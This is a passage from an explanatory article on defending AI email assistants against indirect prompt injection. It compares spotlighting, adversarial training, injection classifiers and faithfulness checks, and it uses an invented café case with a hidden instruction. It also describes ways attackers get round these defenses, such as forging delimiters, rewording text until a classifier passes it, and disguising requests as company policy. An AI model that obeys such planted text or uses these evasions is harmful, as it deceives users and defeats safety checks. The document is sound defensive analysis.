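Some of the protection in the best results may have come from the model failing to understand the text. The encoding figures of zero and 1.8% come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had trouble reading encoded text, and a model that can't reliably read a document can't reliably follow an instruction in it either. Hines and colleagues recommend using encoding only with the most capable models, and at least datamarking with the rest.

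All three models are more than three years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's assistants. The researchers emphasize the differences between defenses more than the absolute rates.

The definition of success is a bigger problem for anyone interested in deceptive answers. Hines and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it took over the model's entire reply. If the model wrote a normal summary and also mentioned the keyword, the attack had failed. This test would probably have counted the false alerts in Gmail, ChatGPT and Copilot as failed attacks too, because they came at the end of otherwise normal summaries. The researchers also tried a looser measure that counts any sign of influence. They report the same trends but no figures, so the paper doesn't show how often a planted line gets into a good summary of a marked email.

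### Marks that an attacker can't copy

Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting because they assume that attackers will eventually see the system prompt and learn how the marks work. An attacker who knows the closing symbol can type it in the middle of an email, and whatever follows then appears to be outside the marked text.

Simple datamarking also fails on text without spaces, which gets no markers. The application can fix this by inserting markers at random places between tokens. It can also choose a new marker for every request. A marker of *k* characters from a set of *N* has *N*<sup>*k*</sup> possible values, so five characters from a set of 20 give 3.2 million. An attacker who learns one marker gains nothing, because the application is unlikely to use it again.

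Encoding untrusted text is risky with a cipher that restores the original when applied twice, such as ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. An attacker could send text already in ROT13, and the application would convert it into a readable command. Hines and colleagues prefer base64, which doesn't have this flaw.

These precautions stop an attacker from forging or escaping the marks, but they can't make the model ignore an instruction that is correctly marked as untrusted. An attacker can keep rewording the instruction until the model follows it.

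### Google DeepMind's tests with adaptive attacks

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind white paper, examines what happens when an attacker does this. In the test scenario, Gemini handles a user's email and can access the user's private information. The attacker controls an email that Gemini reads, and succeeds if Gemini sends them the private information.

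Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), a summary of the white paper, lists six kinds of defense that the researchers compared, some from earlier research and others Google DeepMind's own. The last column of the table, which gives one fairly obvious way an attacker could adapt, is not from Google DeepMind.

| Defense | How it works | How an attacker could adapt |
|---|---|---|
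| In-context learning | The prompt includes examples of attacks and the right response | Use an approach that the examples don't cover |
| Spotlighting | The application marks the outside text | Find wording that the model follows despite the marks |
| Paraphrasing | A model rewrites the outside text first | Rely on the meaning instead of the exact words |
| Classifier | A trained detector checks the text | Reword the text until the detector accepts it |
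| Self-reflection | The model reviews its own response for signs of manipulation | Include an innocent explanation for the request |
| Perplexity filter | The application rejects text that a language model finds improbable | Write fluent, ordinary sentences |

These measures significantly reduced the success rate of fixed attacks, which don't change in response to the defense. Spotlighting and self-reflection were among the successful measures, but both were much less effective against attacks adapted to them. Google DeepMind warns that a defense tested only on fixed attacks offers "a false sense of security".

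Google DeepMind automated the search for attacks, a practice known as automated red teaming. A typical program writes a planted instruction, tries it on the defended assistant and checks the response. It rewrites the instruction, keeping what worked, and tries again. The defense stays the same, so every failed attempt gives the program information about how to get past it.

A low success rate on a fixed set of attacks can mislead, because it is an average over the whole set, and a real attacker can choose the most effective ones. With datamarking, attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded in 3.1% of 1,000 documents, so about 31 planted instructions still worked. An attacker who can test the instructions first will send only those that worked, or new ones modelled on them. Some of the 31 may have succeeded by luck, since a model's replies vary, but the attacker can find that out by repeating the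 test.

Finding it may not be hard, because anyone can open an account with a public assistant, send themselves emails and read the summaries. Martin and Yeung did this when they tested Gemini in 2024.

An adaptive test shows only what one search program found in a certain number of attempts, and a better program or more attempts might find more. A high attack success rate is therefore good evidence that a defense is weak, but the defense's strength is only provisionally supported by a low rate.

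### Training the model to resist

Google DeepMind also trained Gemini itself to ignore planted instructions, a process it calls model hardening. The automated program first produced planted instructions that succeeded in getting sensitive information. The researchers then put those instructions into realistic scenarios and trained Gemini to respond with the correct answer to the user's original request. This is a form of adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks that succeed against it.

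Google DeepMind reports that the training lowered the attack success rate without significantly affecting Gemini's performance on normal tasks. Unlike a longer prompt, training can teach the model from thousands of attacks without taking up space in every request. But Google DeepMind says that no model is completely immune, and that the aim is to make attacks harder and more expensive.

It is unclear how much the training helps with deceptive answers. In principle, a model that has learned to ignore planted instructions and answer the user's question should also ignore an instruction to add a false alert. But the training examples involved attempts to steal private information, which are easier to recognise than a false alert. 0DIN's false password alert appeared in Gmail seven weeks after Google DeepMind published its summary, although the hardened model may not have written the alert.

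Other researchers have combined training with marking. StruQ reserves special delimiters for outside text and trains a model to ignore any instruction between them, using examples with and without planted instructions. A filter deletes any copies of the delimiters from a document before the model receives it, so an attacker can't close the marked section early, as they could with ordinary symbols. SecAlign uses similar delimiters and filtering, but trains the model to prefer responses that follow the trusted instruction over responses that follow the planted one.

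Both methods reduced the success rate of handwritten attacks to almost zero. An established automated attack succeeded against StruQ about 60% of the time but almost never against SecAlign. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, then designed an attack based on how such models work internally. It succeeded against SecAlign in 57% of cases with the Llama-3 model and 75% with Mistral.

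Pandya and colleagues gave their attacker complete access to the model's internal values and the full prompt, which they acknowledge is often unrealistic. Nobody outside Google has that access to Gemini, but anyone can download an open model such as Llama-3, so a company that builds an assistant on one has to take this kind of attacker more seriously. The result also changes how to read SecAlign's earlier score, because SecAlign survived an attack that searched automatically for weaknesses but failed against one designed for its type of model.

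*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a model that learns to treat marked blocks as data, never as instructions. In its tests, an attack counts as successful if the model follows the planted instruction.

### What tests from 2026 measure

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as agents that run commands on a computer. The attacks were instructions planted in places such as file names, settings files and program output. Averaged across the models, 19.6% of attacks succeeded, with rates for individual models ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%.

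They also tested defenses on cases where attacks often succeeded. Stronger instructions in the prompt reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, although some models then did their legitimate tasks less well. This effect was much larger than that of the plain warning on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024, possibly because newer models follow their system prompts more closely. Classifiers designed for chat safety only reduced the rate to about 44%. Stronger instructions are not the same as marking the text, so the 14.3% doesn't show how well spotlighting works on current models. The attacks also came from 56 prepared scenarios, so the rate could differ against an attacker who has adapted to the new prompt.

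Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2026 study of 13 models, some of them frontier systems with their defenses in place. Attackers beat all 13 and produced more than 8,000 successful exploits.

Some recent tests do use spotlighting, but a poor score under that name may reflect its weakest form, delimiting. *RAISED* (2026), a study of training agents to resist injections, uses the delimiting version for comparison, although Hines and colleagues advise against it. The study took this version from AgentDojo, a well-known set of agent tests. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tries spotlighting on three small open models that manage a simulated computer network, and records which tool each model chooses.

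Testers are also using stronger attackers. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan used a program called Shade, which it had trained on a wide range of attack strategies. Gray Swan recorded 85 sessions of coding and personal assistants, inserted an attack written by Shade into each one, and replayed the session from that point with the new model. An attack succeeded if the model achieved a set objective in its next turn. Shade had trained against Anthropic's Claude models, so its attacks may be less effective against other companies' models, which could then look safer than they are. The report advises caution in comparing different models' results.

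Most of these tests don't measure how often an assistant misleads its user. The five types of attack in *INFUSE* are stealing data, tampering with data, gaining extra permissions, disabling safeguards and introducing malicious software components. *AgentPhishing* (2026) is closer to the subject, since it sends email agents phishing messages that adapt to them, but it evaluates how the agents behave. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) does examine whether the user could tell from the agent's final reply that it had carried out a planted task. A reply that doesn't reveal the task may mislead the user, but the attack itself is still an unwanted action.

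*Clouding the Mirror* (2026) tests whether language models give false answers when asked if web pages are phishing pages. The researchers put 25 different messages into the pages to influence the models' decisions. One message presented the page as a university research site with dummy content, and GPT-5 concluded that the page was not phishing. Another told GPT-5 to answer as a police dog. GPT-5 then failed to give a usable yes or no, although its explanation still described signs of phishing. A person reading the explanation might have noticed this warning, but a program that reads only the verdict would have missed it.

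*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) builds the distinction between actions and answers into its tests, which change one feature of an attack at a time and keep the user's task the same. In one pair, the first planted instruction tells the assistant to email the user's files to a stranger. The second tells it to add a sentence to its reply giving the stranger's address as the contact for technical support, and then to finish the user's task. The second instruction would produce almost exactly the kind of deceptive answer that Permiso and 0DIN demonstrated. This comparison could show whether a defense developed against data theft also works when the only harm is a false sentence. Running it with and without datamarking, and with attacks adapted to the markers, would fill the largest gap in the evidence on spotlighting.

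### Why marking doesn't expose a false statement

Suppose the building manager's email contains an instruction for the assistant to say that the tenants' rent is going up. If spotlighting works, the model ignores the instruction and the summary doesn't mention the rent.

Now suppose that someone pretending to be the manager writes, "From next month, please pay your rent into the new account below." This request is addressed to the tenant, who has asked what the email says, so a good summary has to include it. The model can recognise every word as outside text, obey none of it and still pass on the fraud. If the model left the request out and the email were genuine, the tenant would miss a change of account.

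Spotlighting helps the model tell where a statement came from, but the source alone doesn't show whether the statement is true. To judge the request about the rent, the assistant would need other information, such as the account number in the lease or an earlier message from the real manager.

The same problem affects agents that act on what they read. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes test emails that falsely claim that a manager has already approved something or that company policy allows it. The rules for writing the emails forbid any explicit call for the assistant to act. They also require the harmless emails to include the word "assistant", so that a model can't use it to spot the attacks. An instruction to ignore commands in marked text doesn't cover such an email, because it relies on a false claim instead of a command. *Beyond Instruction Override*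 (2026) is a benchmark of attacks that also go beyond obvious commands, by tampering with the user's task instead of replacing it.

A developer could be stricter and tell the model to distrust everything in marked text. That might suit a phishing detector, which should be suspicious of a page's claims about itself, but it would make a poor email assistant, because nearly everything useful in an inbox comes from other people. Even the rule against obeying instructions in marked text can cause problems. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever their manager's email requires, the marked text contains the instructions the user wants it to follow.

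Marking can still improve how the assistant words its summary. If the email's text is marked, the model can write "The sender asks you to pay your rent into a new account" instead of "You need to pay your rent into a new account". The first version at least makes clear that someone is asking for money, though the tenant still has to find out whether that person is the manager. The developer would have to request this wording in the system prompt, since the tenant never sees the marks themselves.

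## Classifiers that look for injected instructions

An injection classifier tries to pick out the few emails that contain an injected instruction, whereas spotlighting treats every email the same way. Google publishes no error rates for the classifiers that protect Gemini, so most of the public evidence comes from classifiers that researchers can download and test.

### From a text to a score

Developers usually build a classifier from a small language model that sorts texts instead of writing them. They train it on harmless texts and on texts with known injections, until it gives the injections high scores and the harmless texts low ones. The classifier then estimates the probability that an email contains an injection. If the estimate is above a threshold that the developer has chosen, the application flags the email. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless emails,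 so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

PromptGuard, a free classifier from Meta, is a typical example. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, set its threshold at 0.5 because its scores tend to be either below 0.2 or above 0.8. Changing the threshold a little therefore makes hardly any difference, and an attack that PromptGuard misses often scores too low for any sensible threshold to catch.

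They also showed how much a classifier can depend on telltale phrases. They tested PromptGuard on about 1,000 simulated cases in which a tool returns data containing a planted request. One version of the attack contains only the request, and the other adds an emphatic sentence telling the model to disregard everything it was told before. With GPT-4o as the assistant, PromptGuard cut the attack success rate from 38.6% to 0.1% when that sentence was present, but only from 34.4% to 33.8% when it was absent. PromptGuard seems to have learned to recognise the added sentence much better than the request itself.

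### Blocking an answer or removing a passage

Suppose a classifier flags the building manager's email about the lift. If the application refuses to summarise the email, the tenant doesn't read about the free cake, but also doesn't learn that the lift is closed on Tuesday. Removing only the line about the cake would give the tenant an accurate summary, but the application would have to know where the injected instruction begins and ends, and a single score for the whole email doesn't show this. A system can also flag the right email and then cut the wrong sentence, so it makes sense to test detection and removal separately, as *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) does.

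A developer can also use a general language model to detect injected instructions. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this with models such as GPT-4.1, without extra training. The application asks the model whether a text contains a prompt injection and, if so, to copy out the injected part. The copy often differs from the original in spacing or punctuation, so the application searches the text for the same words in the same order and deletes the stretch they cover.

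PromptArmor was tested on AgentDojo, in which simulated assistants handle tasks such as banking, travel and office chat. With GPT-4.1 as the detector, it wrongly flagged 0.56% of the harmless texts and missed 0.13% of the injected ones. With GPT-4o, the figures were 0.07% and 0.23%. Attacks succeeded 54.5% of the time without a defense and less than 0.5% of the time with either detector. A trained classifier from the security company Protect AI did far worse, wrongly flagging 28.4% of the harmless texts and missing 22.0% of the injected ones.

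The choice of model matters a great deal. The older GPT-3.5 missed 60% of the injected texts. When the researchers added a definition of prompt injection to the request, it missed 16%, but its false positive rate rose from 0.06% to 11%. Changing the wording can therefore have much the same effect as lowering the threshold, but it gives the developer less control.

Wang and colleagues propose DataFilter, a language model that receives the user's request along with outside text and reproduces the outside text without the injected instructions. To train it, they took about 19,000 ordinary tasks, planted an instruction from one task in the text of another, and taught the model to reproduce the original text. They also included texts with nothing planted in them, so that the model would learn to leave harmless text alone.

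The filter needs the user's request to work well. A preliminary version that didn't receive it stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but did so by deleting anything that resembled an instruction. Such a filter would delete most of a harmless email in AgentDojo that contains a to-do list for the week.

Because DataFilter rewrites the text, it can also introduce mistakes. Early versions sometimes made up an ending or repeated the text endlessly, and the researchers changed the training to prevent both. In an assistant that summarises email, an invented sentence could mislead the user even without an attacker.

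With GPT-4o as the assistant, the strongest of four fixed attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 42.5% of the time without a defense and never with DataFilter. The highest success rate for any of the four with DataFilter was 1.2%. When there was no attack, the assistant completed 79.4% of its tasks with DataFilter and 81.4% without it. It completed 72.2% with PromptArmor, which sometimes deleted harmless text, and 71.1% with PromptGuard. Wang and colleagues wrote their own version of PromptArmor because its code wasn't available, so their results for it are less certain than those for DataFilter.

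AgentDojo counts unwanted actions, but the same study also uses a test set called SEP, which comes closer to measuring deceptive answers. In SEP, the planted instruction leads to a recognisable answer, and the attack succeeds if that answer appears anywhere in the reply. An otherwise good reply with a planted sentence would therefore count as a successful attack, which it did not in the main results of the original spotlighting study. The table gives the success rates for the simplest attack and for one written as if the user had changed their mind.

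| Defense, with GPT-4o as the assistant | Plain instruction | False claim about the user's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 35.9% |
| PromptGuard | 14.0% | 33.7% |
| PromptArmor | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| DataFilter | 3.4% | 2.2% |

PromptGuard made almost no difference here, while both methods of removal worked well against these fixed attacks.

Removal, unlike blocking, can hide the filter's mistakes from the user. If the filter deletes "Please pay by Friday" from a genuine invoice, the summary will read smoothly and the user won't know that a deadline is missing. A developer can fix this by leaving a notice in place of the deleted passage, as an output filter does when it redacts a phone number.

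### Why most flags would be false

Even a classifier with low error rates can be wrong nearly every time it flags an email, because malicious emails are rare. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains an injected instruction, and the classifier detects 95% of these but also wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. (All three figures are invented.) Out of a million emails, 100 would be malicious and 999,900 harmless. The classifier would flag 95 of the malicious emails and 9,999 of the harmless ones, so only 95 of its 10,094 flags, or 0.94%, would be correct.

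In general, if *p* is the share of emails that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, the result depends mostly on how *f* compares with *p*. Perfect detection would raise the share only from 0.94% to 0.99%. A lower false positive rate does much more:

| False positive rate | False flags per million emails | Correct flags | Share of flags that are correct |
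|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 95 | 90% |

The table keeps detection at 95%, which is optimistic because raising the threshold to get fewer false flags usually makes a classifier miss more attacks too. If lowering the false positive rate to 0.01% reduced detection to 60%, the classifier would miss 40 malicious emails instead of five, and 37.5% of its flags would be correct.

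This problem can be easy to miss in test results, because the share of flags that are correct depends on the mix of texts. On a test set in which half the texts are malicious, 99% of the original classifier's flags would be correct.

PromptArmor's false positive rate with GPT-4o is 0.07%, which is good by these standards. But if one email in 10,000 were malicious, it would still produce about seven false flags for every correct one. This estimate also assumes that real inboxes are no harder to classify than the simulated data in AgentDojo, which seems unlikely because people receive security newsletters, instructions from managers and forwarded chatbot prompts. The true share of malicious emails is unknown. Khodayari and colleagues found injected instructions on about eight web pages in a million. If malicious emails were as rare, about one in 1,300 flags from a classifier with 95% detection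 and a 1% false positive rate would be correct.

The effect of a false flag depends on what the application does with it. Suppose a user asks for a digest of 50 harmless emails, each with an independent 1% chance of being falsely flagged. There is a 39% chance of at least one false flag. An application that blocks the whole answer would therefore refuse about two digests in five, while one that removes only flagged emails would leave out about one email in a hundred. Removing only the flagged passage would lose even less. If the application shows flags to users, false alarms also affect how they respond to later warnings.

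An application can also have a slower but better model recheck flagged emails. If that model also had a 1% false positive rate, and its errors were independent of the first classifier's, about 100 of the 9,999 false flags would remain. In practice the errors probably overlap, because both could wrongly flag an article that quotes an injection to explain it.

### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

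The error rates so far come from tests with fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against attackers who kept adjusting their approach. Most of the 12 had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations. Against the adaptive attacks, most had rates above 90%.

Two of the defenses deal with users who try to get harmful material out of a model, and the other ten deal with prompt injection. Those ten include spotlighting with delimiters; "prompt sandwiching", which repeats the user's request after the outside text; and the trained models StruQ and Meta SecAlign. Four more are classifiers: PromptGuard, Protect AI's detector, the similar PIGuard, and Model Armor, a commercial service from Google. The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, each rely on a hidden test.

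Data Sentinel gives the suspicious text to a second model and tells it to repeat a secret code and ignore the text. If the model doesn't repeat the code, the text probably contained an instruction that it followed instead. The attack program evaded this check in every case. Its planted text could slightly redefine the user's task instead of replacing it, so the second model still repeated the code.

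Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker and chose the ones they expected to work best against each defense. The first uses a model's internal values to improve the planted text, the second trains a language model by rewarding its successes, the third is a search program that rewrites earlier attempts, and the fourth is a group of people. Against the classifiers, the researchers used the search program, with up to 800 attempts per case, and the people. The table shows the search program's results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant.

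| Classifier | Legitimate tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search program | Median attempts before a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard gave the most protection, but with it the assistant completed only about half as many legitimate tasks as before. Protect AI's detector reduced task completion just as much and gave less protection. This reduction fits the high false positive rate that Shi and colleagues measured for the detector, since a task that requires several texts can fail if any one of them is wrongly blocked. PromptGuard left the assistant nearly as useful as before but stopped very few attacks.

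The last column leaves out the cases in which the program never succeeded, but it still shows roughly how much work a classifier adds for the attacker. Even with PIGuard, the median was 46 attempts. Someone who tests planted instructions by emailing their own account could make that many attempts in an afternoon, unless the provider notices a stream of flagged messages and steps in.

Many of the successful texts were not obviously harmful. Some presented the attacker's request as company policy or as a routine step in the user's task. Genuine emails often contain similar requests, so a classifier strict enough to catch the attacks would also flag a lot of ordinary mail, creating the false positive problem shown in the calculation above.

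Changing the model sometimes had a larger effect than adding a classifier. With GPT-5 Mini and no classifier, the fixed attack never succeeded and the search program succeeded 75% of the time. Adding PromptGuard left the search program's success rate at 75%, while PIGuard lowered it to 49% and Model Armor to 56%.

The human tests were an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text to insert into the data that an assistant would read, watched what the assistant did with it, and tried again. Nobody told them which defenses were in place. Every challenge was beaten by at least one participant. The search program also attempted 29 of the scenarios and succeeded in 69% of them. The participants together succeeded in all 29, and the best individual who tried them all succeeded in 75%.

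The competition's success rates per submission are harder to interpret. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the assistant, 23.8% of submissions succeeded when PromptGuard was on and 9.3% when it was off. This is probably because the two challenges attracted people with different skills, or because some participants kept resubmitting a working attack to shorten it, which the scoring rewarded. PromptGuard itself is very unlikely to have helped the attackers.

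The search program received the classifier's score after every attempt, an advantage scammers usually lack. Its attacks also succeeded only if the assistant took an unwanted action, such as sending a message or deleting a file. A planted instruction that only has to make the assistant add a false sentence is probably no easier for a classifier to catch, but the study doesn't test this.

Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the assistant plans its actions before it reads any outside text, because the structure of these designs would make their attacks mostly fail. Such designs offer little protection against a deceptive answer. An assistant that plans to read an email and report on it can follow that plan exactly and still report something false.

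### Replies and later tests

The DataFilter study is the closest thing to a published reply from researchers whose defense was defeated. Two of its authors, Sizhe Chen and David Wagner, also worked on StruQ and Meta SecAlign. They and their colleagues concede that the search attack also breaks DataFilter, with a success rate of 83%. PromptArmor did worse, at 93%. Chawin Sitawarin, a leading contributor to *The Attacker Moves Second* and a co-author of StruQ, supplied the results.

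Wang and colleagues call this kind of attacker unrealistic but useful as a worst case, because they assume it knows the system and its defenses. They also wrote attacks on DataFilter by hand, which succeeded no more than 1% of the time. That figure may be more relevant to some developers, because it applies to attackers who know that a filter exists but don't have a program to search for its weaknesses.

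Shi and colleagues had also run an adaptive test on PromptArmor, using an automated program called AgentVigil, and reported a success rate of 0.34%. The gap between 0.34% and 93% shows how much the success rate depends on the attacker. Their own results suggest that AgentVigil had not found strong attacks. The texts it developed against PromptArmor worked only 37% of the time on an assistant with no defense, compared with 70% for the texts it had developed against the undefended assistant.

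An outside test had similar results. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to attack eight defenses, including PromptArmor and DataFilter. None of the defenses could both resist it and leave the assistant fully useful. This result is more relevant to deceptive answers than most, because the tests include question answering and summarising, and the paper gives a phishing link in the reply as an example of what an attacker might want.

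Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defenses, but not Prompt Shields, Microsoft's classifier for developers, or the classifiers inside Gemini. Of the four classifiers they tested, Model Armor is the nearest equivalent because it is also a commercial product whose workings are secret. Its 90% failure rate is a reason to doubt any vendor's claim that rests only on known attacks. The rate for Prompt Shields may differ, since Microsoft trains it on different examples and a company can update a hosted classifier at any time. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful, though limited, because they are fairly easy to install and can block unsophisticated attacks.

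### Text addressed to the detector

A small classifier like PromptGuard only returns a score, so an attacker can't get it to follow instructions, although the wording of an email still affects the score. PromptArmor and DataFilter depend on models that can follow instructions, so an attacker can write instructions aimed at them. Lidzborski warned of the same problem with language models used as judges.

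Phishing detectors built on language models have the same weakness. They examine a page's address, its code and often a screenshot, all of which the attacker controls. Besides the misled GPT-5 verdicts described earlier, *Clouding the Mirror* covers several ways to prevent a detector from giving a usable verdict. Text on the page may trigger the model's safety rules so that it refuses to answer. The text may also make the model reply in a format that the surrounding software can't read, or produce so much output that it reaches a limit before giving a verdict. Attacks of this general kind worked on existing detection systems and real phishing pages as well as in controlled tests.

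The developer therefore has to decide what the application should do when no verdict arrives. If it treats the page as harmless, the attacker can succeed by making the detector fail instead of fooling it. Treating a missing verdict as a flag is safer, but then every ordinary technical fault keeps a page or an email from the user. Developers face the same choice with an injection classifier built on a language model.

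The researchers propose a defense called InjectDefuser, which lowered the attack success rate across several models. It encloses the page in boundaries that the attacker can't predict, much as spotlighting does, and rejects any reply that isn't in the expected format. It also gives the detector a list of genuine web addresses for the brand the page appears to belong to. The attacker can't edit this list. An injection classifier can't make a similar check, because no outside list shows which sentences in an email are genuine.

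### Watching the effect of a text

Some defenses examine what outside text makes the assistant do rather than how the text is worded. MELON runs the assistant twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the assistant takes the same action in both runs, the outside text probably caused it. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the search program succeeded against MELON in 95% of cases when it had information about how MELON works.

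*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of this idea, also tries to keep the user's task going. It pauses the assistant before it acts, cleans the outside text in a copy of the session, and checks whether the assistant would still propose the same action. If not, it removes the suspicious instructions and lets the assistant continue from the cleaned text. None of the AgentDojo attacks tried against it succeeded. Its false positive rate on harmless tasks was 2.06% to 5.15%, higher than the 1% in the invented example, but a false alarm here need not end the task.

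Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the assistant carries out an unauthorised action. Their comparison would be hard to apply to a summary, because a summary is supposed to change when the email changes. If the summary of the cleaned email leaves out the free cake, the filter may have removed either an injection or a genuine announcement.

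## A false answer with no link, phone number or alarm in it

Ines runs a café, and in November her coffee wholesaler emails her a renewal letter. In the visible text, the wholesaler tells her that the price will rise from £14 to £16.50 a kilo on 1 January and that the contract will run for two more years unless she objects in writing by 30 November. The letter also contains an invisible instruction for any AI assistant to report that nothing has changed. Ines asks her assistant for a summary and reads: "Your supplier has sent this year's renewal letter. The terms are unchanged and no reply is needed."

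The case is invented, but the wholesaler has a plausible motive, because it can later point to the visible letter as proof that it gave notice. If Ines buys 1,000 kilos a year, the false summary costs her £5,000. Some real injections have had similar aims. Murray (2025) recounts in *PhantomLint* how a researcher put white text on his own web page in 2023 and got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to give false information about him. Researchers have since hidden text in their scientific papers to get favourable verdicts from AI reviewers.

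### Filters that see only the answer

The filter described earlier finds no phone numbers or links in Ines's summary. Its rule for alarming sentences doesn't apply either, because the summary is reassuring. A developer could add a rule for phrases like "no reply is needed", but that rule would also flag accurate summaries of receipts, newsletters and delivery notices.

A classifier trained on deceptive answers can take the meaning of whole sentences into account, but it can't distinguish a false summary from a true one with the same wording. Suppose Ines's napkin supplier also sends a renewal letter, and its terms really are the same as last year's. The assistant summarises that letter in the same words it used for the false summary, so the classifier receives identical text.

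A filter that reads only the answer *a* blocks it with some probability *q*(*a*), which can't depend on the document. The same answer is true of the napkin letter and false of the coffee letter, so the filter wrongly blocks a true summary with probability *q*(*a*) and wrongly passes a false one with probability 1 − *q*(*a*). These two error rates always add up to 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. A larger classifier or more training data can change *q*(*a*) but not the sum.

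Knowing how often such answers are false doesn't help Ines much. If one in 1,000 is false, the filter makes the fewest mistakes by letting them all through.

The argument applies only to answers whose truth depends on the document. A classifier could still flag a summary in which Ines gets free coffee for life, because that would be implausible whatever the letter contained. An attacker who wants her to believe the summary has good reason to avoid such claims.

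In March 2026, OpenAI compared the task of classifiers that screen incoming text to detecting a lie. The comparison fits a filter that sees only the answer at least as well. The wording of "The terms are unchanged" doesn't show whether it is true, and the context needed to check it is in the letter.

### Comparing the answer with the letter

A faithfulness check tests whether the source text supports each statement in an answer. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of how people judge the faithfulness of summaries, gives instructions for running this check with a language model. The model receives the document and one sentence of the summary. It should accept the sentence only if the document directly supports or trivially implies every factual claim in it. Paraphrasing is allowed, and the model should reject the sentence when in doubt.

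The first sentence of Ines's summary passes because the wholesaler did send a renewal letter. The second fails because "the terms are unchanged" contradicts the price rise. Its other claim, "no reply is needed", is less clear-cut, since Ines can stay silent if she accepts the new price, but one false claim is enough to reject the sentence. The identical summary of the napkin letter passes, so the check can separate two cases that no filter could tell apart from the answer alone.

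The checker has to use only the text that Ines can see. If it also receives the hidden line, it may treat that line as support for the false claim or follow an instruction addressed to it. Khodayari and colleagues looked for hidden text on web pages by opening each page in an automated browser, waiting 30 seconds for it to finish loading, and inspecting the part of the page that contained the text. They checked for signs such as a switched-off display setting or a box no more than one pixel wide or high, so their method could miss text hidden in a new way.

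Murray's tool, PhantomLint, makes an image of the area where a passage should appear, reads the image with optical character recognition (OCR), and compares the result with the text in the file. Words missing from the image are probably hidden, so the tool doesn't need to know how the sender hid them. PhantomLint detected the planted text in all 26 of Murray's test documents, which covered nine hiding methods, including a font that draws every letter as a blank.

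PhantomLint runs this comparison only on passages that resemble known injections, such as requests for a positive review. This helps keep its false positive rate at about 0.092%, but it might miss a line about contract terms. A faithfulness check can skip the search for injections and use the OCR text as its source. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) warns that a detector relying only on OCR may miss content hidden inside a PDF. That is a weakness in an attack detector, but a faithfulness check uses OCR text in order to leave hidden content out.

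OCR can introduce errors, and one misread digit in a price could make an accurate summary fail. OCR can also read text too faint for a person to notice. To reduce this problem, Murray blurs low-contrast parts of the image before running OCR.

### Omissions and open lies

Suppose the hidden instruction is to leave out the price rise instead of denying it. The summary becomes "Your supplier has sent this year's renewal letter and thanks you for your custom." If the letter does thank her, it supports every claim and the summary passes, but Ines still misses the deadline. To catch the omission, the application would also have to list the important points in the letter and look for each one in the summary. It would have to judge which points are important, because a summary is supposed to leave most things out. For contracts, a developer could start with prices, deadlines and obligations.

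The wholesaler could also drop the hidden line and lie openly. The letter now contains the sentence "Your terms are unchanged and you do not need to reply", while the new price appears only in an online price list that the contract refers to. The assistant repeats the sentence, and the faithfulness check correctly finds that the letter supports it. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), a comparison of checkers that need little computing power, distinguishes faithfulness to a given source from factuality, which is accuracy about the world. The assistant's summary is faithful to the letter but not factual, because the price has changed.

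The earlier argument also applies to a filter that reads both the letter and the summary. An honest wholesaler could send the same letter, and the assistant could summarise it in the same words, so the filter must treat the honest and dishonest cases alike.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* contains a proof with the same structure about an agent deciding whether to act. The agent can't distinguish a situation where the action is appropriate from one where an attacker has made it look appropriate, so it must act with the same probability in both. Raising that probability helps the attacker, and lowering it blocks more legitimate actions. The theorem doesn't show that every real system faces such a pair of situations, because that depends on what the agent can verify. An assistant with access to the wholesaler's price list, for example, could tell the two coffee cases apart.

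An open lie in the letter involves no injected instruction and would have misled Ines even if she had read the letter herself. A perfect faithfulness check protects her only as well as reading the letter carefully would.

### An impossibility theorem about filtering by meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) studied output filters that permit or forbid a text according to its meaning, for example by forbidding explanations of how to commit tax fraud. They call this semantic censorship and prove that, under certain assumptions, such a filter can be consistent only if it permits every possible output or none.

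They assume that the model can transform its answer as the user instructs, for example by encrypting it. They also require the filter to treat an encoded text like the original whenever the recipient can decode it, so if an explanation of tax fraud is forbidden, an encrypted copy is also forbidden for a user who has the key. Finally, the filter has no information about which codes the user can decode.

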